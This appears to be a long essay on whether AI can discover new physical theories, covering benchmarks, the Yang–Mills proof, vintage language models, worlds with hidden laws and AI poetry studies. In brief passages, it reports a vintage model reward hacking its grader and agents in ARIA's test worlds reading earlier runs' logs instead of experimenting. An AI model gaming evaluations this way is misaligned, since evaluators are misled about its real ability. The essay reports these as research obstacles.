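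Zahavy explains the difference by saying that Einstein could imagine how falling and accelerating feel, while a model has only text. Einstein did say that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. But physicists have found other principles with little help from their bodies. In 1953 Chen Ning Yang wanted one general principle that would explain the forces between particles, as the science journalist Choi Jun-seok recounts in Segye Ilbo's *양-밀스 방정식이 뭐기에?* (2026). He and Robert Mills found it by extending a symmetry that nobody can feel, in the equations of electromagnetism. Zahavy allows that the imagined experience can be abstract in mathematics. If the same is true in particle physics, a machine may not need a simulated body to do physics.

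He also counts the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction. The solver sees two to five pairs of grids and has to guess the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that AI systems have improved substantially at these puzzles, though people still do better on some tasks designed to be hard for machines. If the puzzles require abduction, models can already do some of it, and the question is how far the ability extends.

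Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, an AI system that learns to simulate its surroundings. He wants an agent to be able to intervene in it, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens inside. DeepMind's Genie is an early version. However, a simulator trained on ordinary footage would at best learn Newton's physics, in which objects in an accelerating box already fall just as they do on Earth. Einstein's contribution was to treat this match as a law instead of a coincidence, and running the simulation doesn't supply that step. The world model would also have to learn from observations that Zahavy himself says were too sparse to suggest the theory. It could still be an easy place to try out ideas. But if a world model would remove the limit, the limit applies to one kind of system and not to machines in general.

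### Good students

Developers may also be training models to think too conventionally. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued this in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, a reply to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf had been a top student who could guess what examiners would ask, but he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher because he had trouble questioning what he had learned. He thinks models have the same weakness, so the result will be "a country of yes-men on servers".

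When Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, he contradicted everything in what Wolf calls his training dataset. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath cannot measure this ability to depart from accepted knowledge, because somebody already knows the answers. By Wolf's standard, AlphaGo's move 37 was only an excellent student's answer, and matching Einstein's work would have meant inventing a game as good as Go. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, made a similar point at a physics meeting in March 2026. According to Physics World, he said that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, unlike the best physicists.

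This is a plausible criticism of training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers they agree with. It applies less to training against a checker, where agreeing with a mistaken expert earns no credit. Some of Wolf's essay is also out of date. He wrote that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but they have since done so in the proofs of 2026.

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published. Each would take a top physicist about a day. Astra matched the human answer on nearly 90% of them. The team then gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Instead of deferring, Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes, and it was right, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in Understanding AI's *I spoke to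 seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per correct answer.

So Astra can contradict experts, even right after they tell it that it is wrong. But it was defending calculations within theories that both sides accepted, whereas Copernicus and Einstein challenged accepted theories.

### The empty category

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics by what is new about them.

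| Category | What is new | A human example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes |
| **B** | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| **C** | A principle or mathematical framework | General relativity | None |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Karl Schwarzschild's solution to Einstein's equations technically belongs in category A, yet it led physicists to black holes. Shalyt and colleagues also see AI moving away from category C. Human physics went from predicting eclipses to Kepler's laws and then to Newton's principles. Early AI programs such as BACON searched for equations, but many of the most successful recent systems make accurate predictions without producing one.

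Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI is held back by a lack of taste rather than creativity, since a large enough search easily produces new ideas. In physics, taste means judging how much work a new idea will take, whether it will be useful and whether it will lead to a test that could refute it. The best physicists have a feel for this but seldom write it down, so models have little to learn it from.

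General relativity shows how hard it can be to judge whether a theory is worth pursuing. Six years after his insight about falling, Einstein had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, and they were wrong. A system rewarded for steady progress would probably have given up. Shalyt and colleagues therefore want AI that can persist with an unpopular idea for years. They also propose a sandbox in which a model suggests provisional axioms, derives their consequences with algebra software and revises the axioms when they lead to a contradiction. This would help weed out inconsistent theories, but would be less useful for choosing which consistent theory deserves ten years of work.

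The empty cell in the table is not strong evidence yet. Language models have been doing research-level physics for two years at most. If physicists make one category C discovery every thirty years, an AI as good at this as the whole profession would have only about a 6% chance of making at least one in two years. The cell will be much stronger evidence if it is still empty after AI has done most of the field's work for a decade.

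### What AI has discovered

Biologists had wanted for decades to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the many shapes they had already worked out by slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, and the version it published in 2021 was far more accurate than earlier programs. People chose the problem and provided the examples, and AlphaFold learned to predict shapes without producing a law of protein folding. Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether a simple law exists. Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* suggests that AI may find many useful patterns too complex for a human to hold in mind, in which case its best work would lie outside category C.

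Newer systems in biology propose explanations as well as predictions. Jedlička names Google's Co-Scientist and the non-profit FutureHouse's Robin. Both use several language-model agents that criticise one another's ideas. Researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist why the same family of mobile DNA segments appears in many species of bacteria. Within two days it suggested that the segments take tails from different viruses. The team had already found this in the laboratory but had not published it. However, a 2023 paper by the same team had described how the segments take viral tails, so Co-Scientist had a large hint. Robin proposed an existing glaucoma drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common form of blindness, and people then tested it on cells.

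In both cases people chose the problem, and the new hypothesis relied on biology already known. But going from a puzzling fact to a possible cause is abduction in Peirce's original sense. Zahavy's claim therefore has to be about inventing new rules, since machines can already guess at causes using known rules.

The best-known physics result of early 2026 concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe a collision by its amplitude, which gives the probability of each outcome. They had usually assumed that one type of gluon amplitude was zero. A team from OpenAI and several universities found that it isn't zero under special conditions, and worked out messy formulas for small numbers of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro condensed an expression with 32 variables into a single line and then, within minutes, guessed a formula for any number of gluons, according to the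 podcast SuperDataScience. The team used a stronger internal model to look for a proof. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* reports that people checked the result independently. The formula was new and belongs in category B, but people had made the surprising discovery that prompted the search for it.

Later in the year, Anthropic used its Claude Science system for a nine-loop amplitude calculation that physicists had proposed as a challenge to AI. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who had publicised the challenge, writes in *Yang-Mills Exists* and earlier posts on 4gravitons that the calculation cost about $1,000 and followed a method physicists had refined over several papers. Another group completed most of the calculation at about the same time with much less help from AI.

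The most ambitious result is OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the framework that Yang and Mills published in 1954 and physicists now use for every force except gravity. Physicists calculate with it using approximations that agree extremely well with experiment, but nobody had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI's model proved this for the pure theory, which covers the carriers of the strong force but not matter such as quarks. It finished the proof on 9 September 2026, and a Lean version followed on 16 October, according to an OpenAI announcement that Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Five physicists confirmed in November that the Lean statement matched the problem.

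The model had human work to build on. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed promising but very complicated techniques for the problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. Witten considers the proof a very important milestone but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work. The remaining part of the Millennium problem is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Witten guesses that this is still far off because there is no comparable human work to start from.

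Woit is harsher. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he denies that the proof solves half of the Millennium problem and sees in it few of the new ideas he thinks physicists need. He also rejects OpenAI's claim to have rigorously completed the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction contains no Higgs field. But even if Woit has underrated the mathematics, the physical principle came from Yang. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, similarly argues in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the Yang–Mills theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line. In quantum gravity, he says, somebody still has to choose the right principles.

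### What physicists find when they use it

Sceptics can no longer rely as much on AI's low scores on physics tests, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 32% on CritPt, a set of research-style problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists, mostly at Yale, to examine six such benchmarks. They traced 308 apparent errors to their sources. Only 19 were the model's fault, while 194 came from flawed questions or reference answers and 95 from faulty grading. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grading program awarded it zero even though this equals the official answer, √6P/18.

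After the physicists repaired or removed bad questions, the CritPt score rose to 87.5%. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but the repairs explain little of the rise. When the team graded the model against the team's own solutions, it scored 83% on the 56 problems they examined, with the original wording. For four of the benchmarks, the audit covered only questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt, so it could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

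Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents fully solved none of them and made much less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model of it, a process he calls "very artistic" in The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*.

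Other physicists draw the line in much the same place. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that most of his work is deciding what to do, and that he is 95% done by the time he has something to calculate. He finds models helpful for learning about neighbouring fields. For people whose work involves more calculation, the change is much greater. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always has something to say. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard was running twenty sessions during his interview, each with ten to twenty agents. (OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, and Anthropic gives Schwartz free use of its models.)

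Physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Schwartz thinks the science in many of the papers is probably solid, but nobody has time to read them all.

### Waiting for nature

AI may have found no new theory of nature because there is too little experimental evidence to work from. Kevin Goldstein, also at Wits, expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, yet he considers a unified theory of quantum gravity highly unlikely soon. He says the main obstacle is experimental. The energies at which quantum gravity should become obvious are about a million billion times higher than those in the Large Hadron Collider, and greater intelligence alone would not provide a more powerful collider. Schwartz, however, said at the March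 meeting where Ginsberg spoke that AI would help unite quantum theory and gravity within five years, according to Vzglyad's *Физики признали искусственный интеллект угрозой традиционной науке* (2026).

Einstein did not need new data to find general relativity, which seems to weaken Goldstein's argument, but astronomers were able to test the theory within four years. Physicists have since written thousands of papers on quantum gravity, and without experiments they can't tell which of them, if any, is right. The correct theory could already exist in a paper that nobody takes seriously. When a reader asked Woit in November about a new machine-written paper on the subject, he declined to spend time on it because he had already seen thousands of similar claims come to nothing. His policy is reasonable, but it means that a category C discovery by a machine could go uncredited.

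Physicists can also make progress without experiments. Von Hippel points out that many disputes between rival theories of quantum gravity are mathematical. For example, physicists disagree about whether loop quantum gravity can produce a smooth space like ours. If they could write such theories in Lean, AI might prove who is right, and the Yang–Mills result is a step in that direction. Such proofs could rule out some theories without showing which of the remaining ones describes the world. Von Hippel also doubts that technical skill will settle the matter, because each theory requires accepting something unpalatable and physicists disagree about what they should accept.

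In areas with small, cheap equipment, AI can speed up the experiments too. Logan Wright's group at Yale lets Claude control the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collect the measurements, and Claude can produce in one night what would take a person a week. This doesn't help with quantum gravity, but it makes a lack of data a poor excuse in fields where such experiments are possible.

To tell the two explanations apart, Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If it finds simple theories there but none in the real world, the theories left to find in the real world may be too complex or too hard to test. If it also fails in the artificial worlds, the problem is the AI.

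High-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, offer a similar test in the real world. Physicists have made many measurements of them but have argued for decades about how they work. Shalyt and colleagues warn that some materials may have no simple theory, because effects at different scales are hard to separate. But if a machine proposed one, laboratories could start testing it without waiting for a new collider.

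## Could an AI rediscover relativity from what was known before Einstein?

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of AGI in which developers would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The answer could be checked without new experiments because physicists have already confirmed relativity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a system passed, "that would be AGI". He described the idea at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026 and said that today's systems clearly could not do it, according to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he repeated it the next day at the New Delhi summit, where he put AGI five to eight years away.

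Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that a machine able to match him would be a superintelligence, according to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He has a point, because nearly every physicist alive would fail the test, and AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it only has to match the median person. Hassabis can reply that he wants AGI to do whatever a human brain can do, which includes what Einstein's did. A system that matched Einstein once, in one field, could still be mediocre at everything else, so it wouldn't have to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

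The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Special relativity was six years old by then, and Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a system trained on everything up to 1911 could read both in his own papers. Zahavy thinks language models cannot find such premises, but he accepts that a model could plausibly derive the rest from them. Passing the test would therefore not refute him unless the training text stopped before 1905, or at least before 1907.

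### A protocol for the test

David Benrimoh of McGill University, David Harel of the Weizmann Institute of Science and three colleagues turned the idea into a protocol in May 2026. It works like this:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough that the system has not seen and assembles everything people knew before it. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test. It must have no other outside knowledge, apart from simulations of the physical world if its design needs them.
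3. The testing team explains which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve, without pointing out the clues that later proved crucial.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. When it asks for experimental data, they supply anything that scientists had or could have obtained. If the experiment was not feasible then, the system can propose another approach, and the experts must see that somebody carries it out.
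5. The test ends when the system declares that it has an answer or gives up. It passes if the answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

Making the system commit to an answer is a good rule, because if it could submit 10,000 theories and let historians pick out Einstein's, the historians would be the ones judging which theory was best.

The third step is harder than it looks. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, as an example of a suitable problem. But nobody had measured time dilation by 1905. It is a consequence of special relativity, so the question would give away part of the answer. If the people who designed the test can make this mistake, other testers probably will too.

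Benrimoh and colleagues leave several matters for later, including time limits, budgets and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also describe a forward-looking version of the test, in which a system gets all of today's knowledge and must make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. This would cost much more and take longer, so they suggest starting with systems that have passed the historical test.

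In the forward-looking version, the answer cannot be hidden in the training text, because nobody has written it yet. But judges would have to recognise a great theory without a known answer to check it against, and if the system found nothing, they could not be sure there was anything to find.

### Models that stop before the discovery

Current models have all been trained on text about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking one to pretend it is 1904 does not reliably exclude later knowledge. Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch, using only text from before a chosen date. Such a model is called a vintage language model.

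Michael Hla tried this with a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it problems that physicists solved later. It had some near misses but did not rediscover relativity. Hla also ran into reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. This is a particular danger when the task is to invent a theory, because a grader that looks for the right phrases may reward a model for sounding like a physicist, and one that has been given the answer may read it into a vague sentence.

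Hla later trained a model on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers. According to *GPT-1905*, the training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger vintage model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because its training text discusses general relativity, but researchers could test whether it can arrive at later ideas. Levine and colleagues suggest Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, the helicopter and the photocopying process.

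To measure how training on old text affects a model's performance, they also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. Roughly half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks.

They also tested whether Talkie could learn to program, although its training text should contain nothing about digital computers. They gave it a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct program it wrote was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie seems to have understood what an inverse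 is, which is impressive for a model whose knowledge stops at 1930, but this is far from showing that it could invent the computer.

### Why these failures say little about larger models

The vintage models are far too weak for their failures to count against the best current AI. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several of them and two modern models the same tests. One test was the harder part of a school science exam, on which guessing scores about 25%.

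| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Harder school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-1900** | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| **TypewriterLM** (Luo and colleagues' own) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| **Talkie** | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| **Qwen3-4B** (a small modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance on an exam of children's science questions. The exam's modern English probably lowered its score, but a model that cannot answer such questions was unlikely to rediscover relativity.

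Vintage models perform poorly even on tests of knowledge about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent earlier periods, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Gemini was trained on far more text about the past than Talkie was.

Much of the old text is also full of errors because it was scanned from paper. Ordinary scanning software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output achieves only 30% of the performance it would get from human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

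The text is also mostly or entirely in English, which is a serious handicap for this test. Einstein published in German, and the geometry Grossmann found for him was in German and French papers. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although its library books also include science.

More text would help, but there may not be enough. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which they estimate would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. That model was far from able to do physics research, so developers would need to improve a vintage model another way, perhaps by training it on mathematics and simulations. They would have to choose this material carefully, because even a library of formal proofs contains mathematics that Einstein did not have.

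When optimists say the vintage models had too little text, a sceptic can reply that they are admitting present methods learn far less from a page than a person does. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 1.4 billion words in 26 years, Einstein's age in 1905. GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens, more than ten times as much. Einstein certainly read much less than that reader, though he also learned from teachers and from seeing and handling things. This is a real weakness of present methods, but it doesn't show that a system with more text, or with other kinds of training, couldn't do what Einstein did.

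### How a success could mislead

If a vintage model did produce relativity, researchers would first have to rule out contamination, in which information about the answer reaches the model. Levine and colleagues tried to filter out later text, but Talkie can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get into the training data through modern introductions or footnotes in old books, or through modern documents with the wrong date.

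Luo and colleagues measured this leakage by asking models about historical events. The chat version of Talkie showed real knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and GPT-1900 of 0.2%. On the same measure, Talkie knew 53% of the events before its cutoff, and GPT-1900 only 13.5%. The low figures for later events are less reassuring when the models remember so little of what they were supposed to learn, because a better model would remember more of the leaked material too.

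Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series. The library had dated the volumes by the year each series began, so later ones got past the filter. Physics journals are also long-running series, so the same error could affect a test in physics, and one misdated volume might be enough to spoil it. The *Philosophical Magazine* started in 1798, for example, and if a catalogue gave that date to a volume from 1920, a model could learn about general relativity from it.

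Even when the old text contains no modern material, a vintage model can pick up modern ideas later, when it is trained to answer questions, because that training often uses modern AI. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model had written. Claude graded Talkie's answers and held practice conversations with it, and a smaller version of Talkie started answering in lists. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by building each of TypewriterLM's practice answers from the words of a single old document, plus a short list of common words. They think that keeping modern knowledge out of a model is crucial for the Einstein test, and that it will probably become harder as models grow.

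Researchers can also disguise a known discovery and give it to a modern model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This method lets researchers test much more powerful models, but the models may still recognize the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters could pick which of two accounts of the same facts was the true reinterpretation. One pair was special relativity and Lorentz's older theory. Across five cases, the model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced.

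The exception was relativity, which it got right every time, because it could recognise this expression whatever the symbols were called:

1/√(1 − v²)

Here v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Any disguised version of relativity has to keep something like this, since it is part of the physics. Lost memories may not fully explain the fall in the other cases. The model's score also dropped from 83% to 25% on two cases the researchers had made up, so meaningful names probably helped it to reason as well as to remember.

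Lorentz had that expression before Einstein, which raises a different difficulty. At 60% of the speed of light it equals 1.25, and a metre rod moving at that speed shortens by that factor to 80 centimetres. Lorentz explained the shortening as an effect of the aether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light. Einstein derived the same equations from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion and that the speed of light is too. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) uses the episode as an example of equations that fitted the data before anyone found the principle behind them.

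A model with a 1905 cutoff could therefore copy the equations from Lorentz, add an aether, and produce something close to a formally equivalent theory. Under Benrimoh and colleagues' rule, it might pass without Einstein's idea. Even the first of Einstein's two principles had already been stated by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré in a 1904 lecture. A strict examiner would ask the model to drop the aether and explain why two observers can disagree about which events happen at the same time, but asking for that during the test would reveal the answer.

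Benrimoh and colleagues call Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA a valuable proof of concept for their test. But the earlier paper on viral tails showed that a system can start very close to the final answer without having access to it. How much the system has to work out for itself matters as much as whether its training text excludes the answer.

### Worlds with hidden laws

The laws of a newly invented world can't have leaked into a model's training data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used simulated solar systems to test whether a model that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, would also discover the force behind them, as Newton did. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated systems. The network predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

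They then gave the model examples of the gravitational force on planets and trained it to predict the rest. If it had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, this should have been easy. Another program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force depend on both masses and on the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

From one sample of solar systems, the program recovered this instead:

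F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

According to this formula, the pull on a planet doesn't depend on its distance from its sun. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise on five samples and got five different formulas, three of which leave out distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The network seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked only for orbits.

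But the network had little reason to learn about forces. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation, so Kepler's ellipses were exactly right in this world. Newton's theory earned its place by also explaining falling objects, tides and the small disturbances that planets cause in one another's orbits. A model that never meets these loses nothing by ignoring gravity. (A version with two bodies of similar mass did no better, though it too contained only orbits.)

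The failure also depends on the design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the immediate past, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and instead developed a representation of Newton's forces.

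Optimists can take this as evidence that the limit is easy to remove. But people who already knew the answer chose the changes. The last change also builds in a large part of Newton's picture, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state. Somebody looking for an unknown theory would not know which assumption to build in.

These were small networks trained only on orbits. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has tested much stronger models in virtual worlds where they can run experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an agent system called Albert and five such worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules, all unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments.

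Albert divides the work among several roles, all played by the same language model. An explorer makes the first observations, and a theorist suggests hypotheses and experiments. A director chooses an experiment, and a technician carries it out. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. A fifth role summarises old results when they no longer fit in the model's working memory.

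ARIA gave each model three attempts at every world and counted the best one. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and four of the five in the world of cause and effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all five rules of cause and effect but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 rules, well ahead of models from six months earlier. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on Raju's unpublished physics problems.

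The scoring somewhat overstates the models' ability. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule on one attempt has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. ARIA also did not deduct points for wrong rules, so a theory with five true laws and ten false ones would get full marks, even though it would not be much of a discovery.

Contamination was a problem even in these worlds. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA now isolates each run. It also keeps the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data. ARIA worries, too, that worlds written with AI's help may suit the way AI thinks.

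Even so, the results count against the claim that language models can only repeat rules they have read, because GPT-5.5 worked out chemistry that exists nowhere on Earth. Its work was closer to Kepler's than to Einstein's, though, because it knew that hidden rules existed and had instruments that could reveal them. To test whether a model could discover something like relativity, the designers would have to build a world in which an accepted theory already fits nearly all the data but a very different theory explains the data better.

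### If AI finds laws there but not here

The historical test would sharpen the comparison that Shalyt and colleagues propose between artificial worlds and ours. If an AI has still found no new fundamental theory of nature, its results on the historical test and in artificial worlds would suggest why.

| Artificial worlds | Historical discoveries | Most likely reason for finding nothing new |
|---|---|---|
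| **Succeeds** | **Succeeds** | The remaining theories are too complex, or there are too few data |
| **Succeeds** | **Fails** | It can find rules by experiment but cannot rethink an accepted theory, or it had too little old text |
| **Fails** | **Succeeds** | The historical answers probably leaked |
| **Fails** | **Fails** | The AI lacks the ability |

In the first case, researchers could test which explanation is right by making the artificial worlds harder in two ways. In some worlds, they could remove instruments until the AI had as little evidence as physicists have about quantum gravity. In others, they could keep the instruments and make the laws more complicated. If the AI coped with complicated laws but failed with fewer instruments, the shortage of data would better explain its failure in our world.

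For now the results look most like the second row, with partial success in artificial worlds and none on relativity. But the two results come from different systems. GPT-5.5 ran the experiments in ARIA's worlds, while the models that failed to find relativity were trained on hundreds of times less text and could barely answer school science questions. Nobody has yet tested one system on both, because the models capable of doing the experiments have already been trained on Einstein's findings.

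## Can people tell AI art from human art, and which do they prefer?

A poem can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof or an experiment tests a theory, so the nearest thing to a test is to hide the author's name and ask people what they think. Researchers have used such experiments to measure whether people can tell which work is the machine's, which they prefer when they don't know, and how much a label saying who made it changes their opinion. News reports often treat these as a single question, but one result can favor AI while another favors humans.

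### ChatGPT against the famous poets

The best-known example is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 poetry study. They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet such as Shakespeare or Emily Dickinson and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in that poet's style. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. The five poems they thought least likely to be written by a human were all by real poets, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*.

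In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. Some were told that famous poets had written all the poems, some that an AI had, and the rest were not told who wrote them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the data, which include all three measurements for the same ten poems. The scores below are answers to "How good is this poem?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

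| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| **Detection** | Readers without labels got the source right for 47.3% of the poems, when guessing would give 50% |
| **Preference without labels** | AI poems scored 5.30 and human poems 4.18 |
| **Effect of a label** | Poems scored 0.81 points higher with a poet's name than with an AI label |

Readers noticed a difference between the two kinds of poem, since they rated the AI poems more than a point higher, but they misinterpreted it. Porter and Machery think ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers liked this and took it as a sign of a human author. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each extra point in a reader's rating made that reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to call the poem human. So people can prefer a machine's work, fail to recognise it, and rate it lower when they think a machine wrote it. If the effects simply add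 up, the AI poems would still have been rated about 0.3 points higher if every poem had been labelled correctly.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) found almost nothing original in any of the AI poems, one of which was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. He also found that a simple rule could identify them with about 88% accuracy. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. Nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year or less, though those with more experience did no better. Davis expects that people would score very high after seeing five examples of each kind. A detection test therefore partly measures how familiar people are with the current AI's style.

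### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used better models and better judges. They compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Humans and models got the same brief, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen.

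The team also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. For each author, they then trained a version of GPT-4o to turn such descriptions into that author's prose. They excluded the passages the test was based on from the training data.

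The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They saw one human and one AI passage without labels and chose the better writing. In a separate task, they also saw the famous author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
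| **Better writing, expert judges** | 27% | 58% |
| **Better writing, general readers** | 57% | 70% |
| **Closer to the author's style, expert judges** | 29% | 74% |
| **Closer to the author's style, general readers** | 51% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which make the gaps look larger than win rates do. For general readers judging the fine-tuned writing, it gives a win rate of 70%, or 2.3 wins for every loss, but an odds ratio of 5.42, roughly the square of 2.3. The percentages for prompted AI come from converting the other odds ratios in the same way.

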